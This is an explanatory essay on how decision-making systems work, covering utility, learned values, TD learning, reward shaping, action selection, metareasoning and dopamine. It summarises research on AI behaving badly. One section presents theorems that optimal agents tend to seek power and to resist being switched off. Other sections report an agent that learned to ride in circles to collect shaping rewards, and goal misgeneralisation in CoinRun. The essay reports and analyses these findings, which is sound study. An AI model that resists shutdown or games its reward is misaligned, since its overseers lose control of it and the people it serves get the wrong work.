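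Choosing the weights is harder than in most machine learning because the training data doesn't come with correct answers. People can label pictures of cats, but nobody has a list of backgammon positions with their true values. The system has to estimate those values from simulated or real play while its own policy, and therefore V, keeps changing. Bertsekas says that convergence proofs exist for tables, but that the situation is "much less clear" for compact formulas. The method can still work very well. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned its evaluations by playing against itself for several months, and then nearly beat the human world champion.

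### Learning a guess from a guess

Dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, estimates V without them. Barto and colleagues derive it from the Bellman equation. If the values are right, then U(s) plus the discounted average value of the next state should equal V(s). A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate the average, so it uses the state it actually reached:

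V(s) ← V(s) + α[U(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the *TD error*, and α works as it does in Q-learning. Suppose the forager already has the correct values and leaves the ridge, which it values at 23.2. If it reaches the orchard, the new estimate is 0.9 × 29.7 = 26.7, so the error is +3.5. If it reaches the meadow, the new estimate is 0.9 × 21.9 = 19.7, so the error is −3.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the errors cancel on average and the estimate stays roughly where it is. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal an error much like this.

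A learner can instead wait for the outcome before updating its estimates. Sutton and Barto compare the two approaches using a commuter who keeps predicting how long it will take to get home. On leaving the highway, the commuter expects another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, they expect another 10. They get home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. If α is 0.5, a learner that waits for the outcome raises its highway estimate by 4 minutes, half the difference between 15 and 23. A TD learner raises it by 2.5 minutes, half the difference between 15 and 10 + 10, and does so while still behind the truck.

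TD learning often makes better use of limited data, even though it corrects one guess using another. In another of their examples, a learner has seen eight short runs. Seven started in state B; six of these ended with a reward of 1 and one with 0. The eighth started in state A, moved to B with no reward, and then ended with 0. B is worth about 3/4, since six of the eight runs through it ended with a reward of 1. A learner that averages final outcomes values A at 0, because the only run that included A ended with 0. A TD learner that goes over the same data until its estimates settle values A at 3/4, because A led to B.

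If the Markov assumption is right, 3/4 is the better answer. Building the most likely model from the eight runs and solving it exactly gives the same answer. Sutton and Barto show that, in general, TD learning arrives at the values of the most likely model when it repeatedly processes a fixed set of data. For n states, storing the model could take about n² numbers and solving it about n³ steps, whereas the TD learner stores only n values. So a system can learn the values a model implies without storing the model.

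However, V alone isn't enough to choose actions. A forager that knows only that the ridge is worth 23.2 and the meadow 21.9 doesn't know which action leads to the ridge. It needs a model that predicts where each action leads, a separately trained policy, or a value for each action, as in Q-learning.

### Which decision deserves the credit?

When a player wins a chess game after 40 moves, some of those moves helped, some made no difference and some were probably mistakes. Working out which is which is the *credit assignment problem*. TD learning deals with it by passing credit from each situation to the one before. If a move leads to a position with a higher value than expected, TD learning raises its estimate of the previous position's value without waiting for the final result.

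This is slow when the reward is far away, because in its simplest form each update brings in information from only one step later. Werbos calls this the foresight horizon problem. If one step of a brain's calculation takes a quarter of a second, an hour is 14,400 steps, and looking one step further hardly helps. A learner can instead wait n steps before each update and use the utilities it has seen along the way, plus its estimate for the state it has reached. Barto and colleagues explain that, for any n, this gives a better target on average than the learner's present estimate. This target is often also more accurate than the total the learner would get by waiting to the end, because the full total depends more on chance.

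With a model, it is possible to jump much further. Werbos points out that the series for V can be written as a product:

V = … (I + γ⁴M⁴)(I + γ²M²)(I + γM)U

where I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying out the three factors gives all the terms up to M⁷. Each new factor doubles the number of steps, so 14 factors cover more than an hour, where ordinary sweeps would need thousands of rounds.

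M⁴ predicts where the system will be in four steps, but storing higher powers of M soon takes a lot of space. On a map with a million squares, each linked to four neighbours, M has about four million nonzero entries. A high power of M could have a trillion, because the system can get almost anywhere after enough steps. Werbos also finds it hard to imagine how a brain could do this.

His preferred solution is to divide the future into tasks instead of fixed lengths of time. The value at the start of a task is the utility expected during the task plus the expected value of the states just after it. Take one round trip by the forager, from leaving the meadow until it is next back there. The trip's expected discounted utility is 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.05. It takes two days if the forager misses the orchard and three if it doesn't, so the average discount on what comes afterwards is 0.5 × 0.81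 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.7695. This gives

V(meadow) = 5.05 + 0.7695 × V(meadow)

and the answer is 21.9, with no sweeps at all.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) develop this idea in full in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a block of behaviour an *option*, which consists of a policy, a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. They tested options on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where a move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. When the planner used single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, and most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. When it used options for walking to a hallway, the values spread a room at a time and covered the whole grid in two sweeps.

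That test was about as favourable as possible, since the goal was in a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as the hallway options to reach it. Sutton and colleagues also warn that adding options can slow planning, because the planner has more to consider. In their test, they gave the planner the options and accurate models of them. Finding good blocks without help is harder, and Werbos complained in 2006 that progress on dividing up time had been slower than he had hoped.

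### Working out V at the moment of choice

A system with a model doesn't have to store V. When it has to choose, it can look ahead, compute the values of the available options and then discard those values.

If the forager looks only one day ahead and counts only utility, it stays in the meadow. If it looks two days ahead, staying gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while climbing and going on gives 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5.5 = 5.455, so it climbs. In a larger world, the number of possible futures quickly grows too large to check them all. Chess programs therefore search a limited number of moves ahead and use an approximate V to score the positions where they stop. The more accurate V is, the less they need to search. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero combine search with learned values in this way.

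*Rollout* is a kind of search that takes less computation. For each available action, the system simulates taking it and then following a simple rule from then on. Suppose the forager's rule is to head for the place with the most food tomorrow, so it stays in the meadow but would go on from the ridge. Following this rule is worth 10 from the meadow and 13.05 from the ridge. In the meadow, staying is therefore worth 10, while climbing once and then following the rule is worth 1 + 0.9 × 13.05 = 12.7, so the forager climbs. If it repeats the calculation every day, it keeps climbing and gets 21.9, although following the simple rule alone would have kept it in the meadow.

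Bertsekas reports that rollout often performs far better than the rule it starts from. He also recommends it when conditions change during operation, because the system recalculates each time. However, the forager needs a model and has to repeat the calculation for every choice.

### Putting strategic value into the reward

When distant rewards make learning slow, a designer can add rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily go wrong. Suppose a trainer wants the forager to discover the orchard and gives it a reward of 25 for every day it spends on the ridge. The forager will do best by going back and forth between the meadow and the ridge, and will never deliberately visit the orchard. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes real cases. In one, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded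 for getting closer but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles.

They also found a way to add rewards safely. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The system gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. If we add up these extra rewards over an endless future, with discounting, every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the system starts and not on anything it does, so the best policy is the same as before. Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer doesn't know how the environment works, no other extra reward of this kind is guaranteed to be safe.

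The ideal potential is V itself. With Φ = V, the forager in the meadow scores 1 + 0.9 × 23.2 − 21.9 = 0 for climbing and 1 + 0.9 × 21.9 − 21.9 = −1.2 for staying, so a forager that cares only about its next score would now make the right choice. A system can therefore act far-sightedly without estimating any long-run values, provided that someone else has worked them out and built them into its reward. This also makes utility and strategic value hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because a far-sighted forager and a short-sighted one with quite different scores could behave in exactly the same way.

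### Can a system do without V?

If a system's actions don't affect the situations it will face later, every option has the same future, so the system can pick the one with the highest immediate utility. Brodu's decision about leaving equipment out in the rain is an example, if we ignore how the damage affects later days.

When the future does matter, a system can still find a good policy without estimating the value of any state. *Direct policy search* tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that score well. The forager has only four, and starting from the meadow they are worth:

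| In the meadow | On the ridge | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Return | 10 |
| Stay | Go on | 10 |
| Climb | Return | 5.3 |
| Climb | Go on | 21.9 |

A breeder could release foragers with each policy, add up what each one eats, with suitable discounting, and breed from the best. The winner's descendants would need only a two-row table, and would have neither V nor any way to calculate it.

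The totals in the last column serve the same purpose as V does elsewhere. Each total is an estimate of the meadow's value under one policy, and the breeder needs these estimates to choose between policies. So the breeder still has to take long-run consequences into account. If the breeder counted only the food eaten on the second day, it would select the foragers that stay in the meadow.

Direct search is less efficient because it doesn't estimate the value of each state. Sutton and Barto use noughts and crosses as an example. An evolutionary method plays many games with a fixed policy and counts the wins. If the policy wins, all its moves get credit, including those for positions that never came up. A method that learns values can use what happens during each game. Sutton and Barto still think evolutionary methods can work well if there are few policies, good ones are common or there is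 plenty of time. Evolutionary methods can also have an advantage when the learner can't perceive the full state, because value estimates may then be misleading.

*Policy gradient* methods lie in between. They gradually adjust a policy's action probabilities, making an action more likely if a good total followed it. In the basic version, the system doesn't store values, but each total is a noisy sample of the value of taking that action in that state. Adding a learned V can reduce the noise and, according to Sutton and Barto, may make the method much more efficient. The learned V is optional, and developers often train language models without one.

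There is a strong case that a system needs the information strategic evaluation provides. If actions have delayed effects, something has to take those effects into account, whether during evolution, in training or at the moment of choice. The case for a stored V or a separate critic is much weaker and rests only on saving time and data. Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson of six decades of reinforcement learning, but they also say that estimating values isn't strictly necessary.

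### States that are useful for almost any goal

The ridge is valuable because of what the forager happens to like, but some states are valuable for a much wider range of goals. Money, for example, is useful to people who disagree about nearly everything else.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define a state's *power* roughly as its average optimal value over many possible utility functions. Suppose a traveller can take a road that leads only to town A, or a road to a junction where they can choose town B or town C. They will stay in whichever town they reach. If we give each town a random score between 0 and 1, the first road leads to an average score of 1/2, while the junction leads to an average of 2/3 because the traveller can choose the better of two towns.

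The main results don't depend on that way of drawing scores. Any three different scores can be assigned to the towns in six ways, and in four of them the best town is B or C, so the traveller should head for the junction. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments in which one choice keeps open a copy of everything that another choice offers, plus other options. For an agent that cares enough about the future, being switched off is often like taking the road to town A in that it leaves only one possible future, and most assignments of scores then favour staying on.

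The theorems assume an optimal agent in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the optimality assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and showed that many other ways of making decisions have the same tendency.

A more serious problem is that "most" in the theorems refers to a count of possible utility functions, and nobody chooses an agent's utility function at random. If a designer gives town A the highest score, the traveller will go there however many towns lie beyond the junction. Turner himself argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue its reward at all, which makes theorems about optimal policies an unreliable guide to what training will produce. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined randomly chosen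 desires and found a bias towards keeping more choices open, but not towards some other goals usually on the list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks the biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

I would be a mistake to conclude from this that the effect is imaginary.

An agent that has run out of battery or been switched off can't do most of the jobs people want done, so a designer who wants it to accept being switched off has to build that in deliberately.

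### When learned values stop matching utility

A system usually learns V in one set of conditions and then uses it in others. Suppose the forager's orchards have always had tall trees, and it has learned to give a high value to any place with tall trees. If it moves to a region where the tall trees are pines, it will keep walking to the pines, because its estimate of where good things come from is now wrong. Its utility hasn't changed, since it still gets 10 from a good meal and nothing from a pine cone.

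Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced a well-known case of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters. It had kept its skills but was using them for something other than reaching the coin. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

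The reward was correct throughout training, and a better-written one wouldn't have helped, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on those levels. The behaviour alone doesn't show where the mistake was. The agent could have learned to value the end of the level, or it could have learned just a habit of running right.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected more examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points. The obvious remedy is to vary the training conditions so that the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in a small share of the levels already helped. But somebody has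 to think of the difference in advance to vary the conditions this way. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) instead had the training process search for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. Their agents were more robust than those trained in the standard way, though the method didn't always remove the problem.

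A forager that keeps learning can correct this kind of mistake. Each trip to the pines brings less than the forager expected, so the TD error is negative and the value it assigns to tall trees falls. The CoinRun agent couldn't correct its mistake because its training had ended before the coin was moved. Even a system that keeps learning makes the correction only after the bad outcome, which is too late if the first mistake is fatal.

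## What does it take to choose an action?

Action selection seems to need the least discussion of the four parts, and hardly seems to merit being a separate part. Once the forager has a value for each action, it only has to take the action with the highest value. In the meadow, climbing is worth 21.9 and staying is worth 20.7, so it climbs.

This objection is right about the final step. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) works out how an agent should decide what to think about, and in its model an agent that has finished thinking simply takes the action with the highest expected utility. But the forager has only two actions, knows what they are worth, has all evening to compare them and measures everything in food. Most agents lack at least one of these advantages.

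### Too many actions to compare

A robot arm with seven joints and ten possible forces at each joint has ten million possible actions at every moment. Real forces vary continuously, so no one could list every action. A critic can score any action it receives, but the system also needs a way to propose actions.

One way to choose an action is to search. The robot scores a few dozen random actions, keeps the best ones, tries variations on them and repeats this until it runs out of time. Another way is to train an actor, which maps the situation directly to an action, so most of the computation happens before the robot has to move.

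*Actor-critic* methods train both components together. Suppose the forager is on the ridge. Its actor stores a *preference* h for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

P(a) = e^h(a) / Σ e^h(b)

where the sum covers all the available actions. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The critic currently values the meadow at 10, the ridge at 11 and the orchard at 19. One round of learning goes like this:

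1. The actor draws an action using its probabilities. Say it draws "go on".
2. The forager moves and sees where it has ended up. Say it reaches the orchard.
3. The critic calculates the TD error, which is 0 + 0.9 × 19 − 11 = 6.1. The result was better than expected.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the critic raises its estimate for the ridge from 11 to 11.61.
5. The actor raises its preference for the action it took by 0.1 × 6.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.305, and lowers the other preference by 0.1 × 6.1 × 0.5 = 0.305.

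The forager now has a 65% probability of going on. If it had landed in the meadow instead, the error would have been −2 and the probability would have dropped to 45%. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the good one changes the probability more, so over many trips the actor learns to go on.

The preferences record only how earlier errors adjusted the actor, and don't estimate food or anything else. After training, an engineer could remove the critic and the actor would keep choosing well until the world changed.

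For continuous actions, the actor can output the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. Suppose a car's actor has a mean steering angle of 5°, a standard deviation of 2° and a step size of 0.1. It draws 8° and gets a TD error of +2. The mean moves by the step size times the error times the draw's distance from the mean, divided by the variance. This is 0.1 × 2 × 3/4 = 0.15, so the new mean is 5.15°. The standard deviation also grows a little, because 8° was further from the mean than a typical draw.

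An actor can also learn to act at random in the right proportions, which is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who studies one's habits, the safest policy is to play each move a third of the time. If the opponent does the same, all three moves have equal value, so the player can't find this policy by choosing the move with the highest value, even though the values are correct. A player who breaks the tie by always choosing rock will soon start losing.

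### Choosing when the values are guesses

Suppose the forager finds two berry bushes. It has visited the left bush ten times and found a berry on six of those visits. It has visited the right bush twice and found a berry once. Which should it visit next? This is called a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The agent has to learn how rewarding each option is by trying it, and every try uses up a turn.

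A *greedy* rule takes the option with the highest estimate so far. We can also apply softmax directly to the estimates Q, using probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the *temperature* τ controls how random the choice is. An *upper-confidence-bound* rule adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the option with the highest total:

Q + c√(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of visits so far to all the bushes, N is the number to this bush, and c sets the size of the bonus.

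| Rule | Left bush | Right bush | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.6 | 0.5 | Left |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | Usually left |
| Upper confidence bound, c = 1 | 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61 | Right |

Suppose the left bush really has a berry on 60% of visits and the right bush on 80%. The greedy forager will go back to the right bush only if the left bush's average falls below 0.5, and there is about a 70% chance that this never happens. In that case, the forager would get a fifth of a berry less per visit, on average, for the rest of its life and never find out that the right bush is better.

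The softmax forager will find out, because it keeps trying both. But softmax ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. The forager would still visit the right-hand bush 27% of the time after 2,000 visits and 1,000 berries, when it had almost nothing left to learn. The temperature τ also matters a lot. At τ = 1 the choice is nearly a coin toss, and at τ = 0.01 it is nearly greedy.

The upper-confidence rule does use the number of visits. Two unsuccessful visits in a row to the right bush would send the forager back to the left one. The bonus for a neglected bush grows with the total number of visits, so the forager will eventually check it again.

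It isn't obvious that exploring belongs to action selection. Suppose the forager knows that each visit to the left bush has a 0.6 chance of yielding a berry, and that the chance at the right bush is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. With three visits left, it should go left every time and expect 1.8 berries. With four left, it should try the right bush first and return to the left if the results are poor. That plan yields about 2.45 berries on average, versus 2.4 from always going left.

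A value function could include this benefit if it scored both where the forager is and what it knows, as a value function over the belief states of a POMDP does. The forager could then be greedy again. In some bandit problems, a number called the Gittins index can be computed separately for each option, and always taking the option with the largest index is optimal. Exploration rules are mostly easier-to-compute substitutes for calculations like these, which soon become impractical in larger problems.

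### When should an agent stop thinking?

Unlike the forager, whose calculations took no time, a chess player uses up clock time by thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald introduced the theory of *rational metareasoning* in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). It treats each computation as an action the agent can choose. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the loss from the time spent computing. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and then act.

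*Learning to select computations* (2017) models thinking as a separate Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, each of which carries a penalty.

Suppose a game-playing program has one move that wins 70% of the time. A second move wins either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and the program can simulate games to find out which. Each simulation uses clock time worth one percentage point of winning chances. One simulated win would raise the second move's estimate from 50% to 68%, which isn't enough to change the program's choice, so a program that looks only one simulation ahead would not simulate at all. But two wins in a row, which happen 34% of the time, would raise the estimate to 76%. The program should therefore simulate once, and again if the first simulation is a win, because this plan improves the decision by about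 2.2 points and uses clock time worth 1.5 points on average.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues computing whenever the one-step rule does. The one-step rule often stops too early, however, because changing one's mind tends to take more than one computation. They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. Knowing the second move's true win rate would be worth 5 points to the program, because half the time it could win 80% instead of 70%. The best policy therefore runs at most five simulations on average.

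On a particular occasion, an optimal agent can spend far more time on a decision than the decision was worth. If wins and losses cancel out, the agent can be exactly as unsure as when it started. If thinking was worthwhile then, it still is, because the time already spent is gone whether or not the agent continues.

The agent also has to decide what to think about. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and option C has a known value. Finding out the exact value of A or B subtracts 0.2 from the total. If C is worth 0, the agent should investigate A first, for an expected total of 1.05 compared with 1.01 for starting with B. If C is worth 1, it should start with B, for 1.2 compared with 1.14. The best option to investigate first therefore depends on C, even though A and B are unchanged. This rules out giving each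 option a fixed score for how much it deserves thought, as the Gittins index does for bandits.

Programmers have used bandit rules to choose which computations to run, including in MoGo, a successful Go program. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing computations differs from a bandit problem. A forager who visits a bad bush loses a meal, but simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore examine bad-looking moves too rarely, and they don't specify when to stop. Rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better than bandit rules on one-off choices and in Go.

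Thinking and acting are harder to separate outside games. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that operate computer programs through their screens. Such an agent may have to click on something to get the information it needs, so a step in its thinking can change the world. Deadlines cause a different problem for the robots in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), whose computations must all finish by a fixed time. The paper's method can't use the usual value of computation, which scores each computation separately, because time spent on one is taken from the others.

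Thinking longer to find the best option is also mostly wasted effort when the leading options are nearly equal, as they sometimes were for Pugh's production scheduler.

### One body, several needs

Suppose a patch of food and a pond are some distance apart. The forager's hunger is 6 and its thirst is 5. A bite reduces hunger by 2, a sip reduces thirst by 2, and walking between the two places raises both by 1. The forager always serves its larger need. It starts at the food:

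| | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 |
| Takes a bite | 4 | 5 |
| Walks to the pond | 5 | 6 |
| Takes a sip | 5 | 4 |
| Walks back to the food | 6 | 5 |

It is now exactly where it started, and will walk back and forth forever. If it had taken three bites before leaving and then three sips, it would have ended with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 0.

This forager uses a *winner-take-all* scheme, in which the strongest demand controls the whole body. Such a scheme doesn't need a central controller. In a simple version that Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard described in 1982, each module switches itself off if it detects a stronger signal from another module. Some robots use a fixed order of priority instead, so that fleeing always overrides sleeping. Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, resolve similar conflicts between demands.

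In other designs, the modules vote. Suppose the hunger module gives 3 votes to going north, 2 to north-east and 0 to south, while the module for fear of a predator gives 0, 2 and 3. North-east wins with 4 votes, although it was neither module's first choice. A winner-take-all scheme would have sent the forager north or south.

Voting wouldn't stop the forager from pacing between the food and the pond, because the votes would change after every bite. The forager needs some persistence. If it switches only when the other need is ahead by at least 4, it takes all three bites before leaving. This margin is a crude replacement for a good estimate of long-run value, which would also stop the pacing because it would take the walk into account.

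The philosopher Michael Bratman gives persistence a larger role. He distinguishes intentions from desires by *commitment*. Someone can want both to go to a party and to stay at home, but once they intend to go, the intention normally lasts until they have gone. They also base other plans on it, such as buying a present and booking a taxi. Winner-take-all schemes lack this commitment, because a demand loses control as soon as another becomes stronger.

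Programmers have turned Bratman's account into *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) designs. A typical BDI program repeats this loop:

1. It finds the plans in its library that fit recent events.
2. It chooses among them and adds the chosen ones to its intentions.
3. It carries out a step of its current intentions.
4. It checks for new events, and drops the intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

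Committing to an intention saves the program from reconsidering everything at every step, but it can also make the program keep an intention it should drop. A forager that intends to visit an orchard should give up if it sees that the orchard has burned down, and step 4 provides for that. It should also give up if it finds a better orchard on the way, but the rule about impossible intentions doesn't cover that case. BDI programs don't normally look ahead to compare the results of their plans, and someone else has to write those plans.

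Molina treats adopting goals and selecting actions as separate functions, and puts the coordination of reactive behaviours under execution. This seems sensible, since the BDI loop and the competition between hunger and thirst have little in common except that both lead to bodily movement.

### Is there a decision-maker inside the decision-maker?

An "executive" that did all these jobs would have to settle contests between needs, decide when to stop thinking and keep the system to its plans. To make those decisions, it would seem to need its own utility, model, strategic evaluation and action selection. Its action selection would then need a smaller executive, and so on without end.

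Pugh suggests that a central control unit, perhaps near the thalamus, coordinates the brain's many processors. He expects readers to object that he has only put a small decision system inside the main one. He replies that computers also have central control units, which are usually quite simple and work without an endless series of further controllers.

Pugh is right that the regress can stop, because the selectors described above work by fixed rules, and nothing has to decide how to apply them. Taking the larger of two numbers requires no utility function or model. Modules that switch each other off don't need a central unit. A timer can end a search, and a margin of 4 can keep a forager eating.

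Whether a simple controller is good enough is harder to say. Deciding what to think about is the most difficult case, because the calculation itself takes time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable. An agent that tried to choose perfectly would also have to decide how long to spend choosing, which would restart the regress. But the paper also notes that some metareasoning can be better than none at all or trying to do it perfectly, and that one-step rules have beaten planners with no metareasoning. The controller can be simple if we accept that it will sometimes stop too soon.

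Pugh's comparison with computers also leaves out the programmer. A computer's control unit can follow a simple list of priorities because somebody has already worked out which tasks matter most. The forager's margin of 4 works only for bites, sips and walks of a certain size, and in an animal, evolution or learning would have to find the right number. So a simple executive doesn't need a decision-maker inside it, but setting it up may well have taken a good decision-maker or a lot of trial and error.

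### When does selection need its own mechanism?

Selection is just the last step of evaluation when the agent can score every available action, the scores already include the benefits of learning and the losses from switching, and one action scores highest. When these conditions fail, engineers often build separate selectors, though usually for convenience. For example, a search guided by a critic can replace an actor, and a value function that accounts for what the agent knows can replace an exploration rule.

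An agent more clearly needs something beyond the values of its actions when those values are correct but leave the choice open. In rock-paper-scissors, the player also needs a source of randomness. Petersen's mule can't rank hay against water, and further evaluation can't help because the mule has no preference to discover. It still has to pick one, and may also have to remember what it has already turned down. The current values of the actions also don't determine when to stop revising those values, so any agent that deliberates needs a stopping rule, even if it is only a timer.

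A system can also select actions without evaluating them. The vacuum cleaner does this with a rule and the thermostat with a switch made from a bending metal strip, and neither scores anything. This makes action selection the easiest of the four parts to defend as a "must", since a system that never settles on an action doesn't act. But it is a weak requirement if mechanisms this simple can meet it.

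## Does the brain divide the work in this way?

Pugh thought that evolution had probably converged on the engineers' design, and Werbos has matched the parts of his networks to regions of the mammal brain. If they are right, experimenters should be able to change one part of an animal's decision-making without changing the others. For example, they could change how good something is for an animal without changing what the animal expects to happen.

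### A sudden taste for salt

The best candidates for a source of utility are the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem below it. They monitor needs such as food, water and salt, and an animal can respond to some of their signals without learning how. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) showed this with *optogenetics*, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. When they switched on one group of hypothalamic neurons in well-fed mice, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training.

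How good something is also depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of warmth, which feels better when one is cold, and seawater, which becomes pleasant to an animal short of sodium. If the brain has a utility function, that function has to score the animal's body as well as its surroundings.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used salt to separate utility from learned value. They trained 12 rats in a box where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall. A tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

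After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, and they lost interest in the salt lever once their sodium levels recovered.

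A stored value for the lever can't explain this, because everything that had followed the lever was disgusting. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted saltiness, and judged saltiness by their current need. They can't have learned that salt is good for a depleted rat, so evolution must have supplied that judgement. The four-part scheme predicts this kind of separation between what the rats remembered and how they valued it.

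Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation in which a factor κ represents the state of the brain:

present value = (learned value + log κ) + γ × value of what comes next

In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20, the first term becomes −2 + 3 = 1 and the lever immediately becomes attractive. But the same κ would also add 3 to the lever that predicted nothing, which the rats continued to ignore. The brain must therefore boost only the cues for salt, so it has to know which lever predicts salt. Robinson and Berridge accept that the effect depends on such a sensory memory.

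Actions don't always change as quickly. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that got them salt didn't do it more when first depleted of salt, but only after tasting salt while depleted. In others, depletion immediately made rats press a lever they associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue makes the difference. If so, one rat can value the same salt in two ways at once, which is hard to fit into a scheme with a single V.

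In separate rats, the researchers also measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The salt lever and depletion together raised Fos by about 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, and by over 450% in an area of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. Depletion alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. So the need for salt may begin with signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it also affects the circuits that respond to learned cues.

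### Dopamine as an error in value

The best evidence for something like a critic comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across much of the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the TD error, the difference between a situation's predicted value and what the next step reveals. Suppose a light comes on at random times and a drop of juice follows shortly after. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the errors should be:

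| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, with juice | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, without juice | +1 | −1 |

The neurons behaved much like this. At first they fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned what the light meant, they fired at the light instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due.

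Dopamine also affects learning, so it isn't just a by-product. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts sugar water, it normally learns little about a second cue presented with the first, because it already expects the sugar. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that most experiments of this kind had measured only behaviour, so they couldn't show whether dopamine creates values in other neurons. The study reports that dopamine does create them.

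The errors seem to be in units of utility rather than amounts of juice. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compared two gambles. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml with equal probability and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so both averaged 0.65 ml. The animals' choices implied that the riskier gamble had a higher expected utility. A TD model trained on the dopamine responses to these amounts also learned a higher value for the riskier gamble.

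That is impressive evidence that the brain uses both kinds of information. But the TD error is a single number that combines utility with two estimates of strategic value, so a neuron that signals it stores neither U nor V.

### Does the animal know what its action will bring?

A model-free forager is slow to adapt to a frost in the orchard, while one with a model can adapt at once. *Outcome devaluation* experiments look for the same difference in animals. In a classic version by Adams and Dickinson (1981), rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food for free. After the rats ate one of the foods, the researchers gave them a drug that causes nausea, which made that food disgusting to them. When the rats were later tested with a lever that no longer delivered food, they pressed it less if it had produced the food they now found disgusting, so they must have remembered which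 food the lever produced.

Adams (1982) found that practice can remove this effect. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 presses kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. A rat can therefore have the information it needs to stop pressing without using it.

Feeding the rats beforehand is a less precise test. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), eight rats worked less for food pellets after filling up on either those pellets or ordinary chow, so general fullness could explain both results. The study still attributes changes in dopamine release to both model-based and model-free mechanisms.

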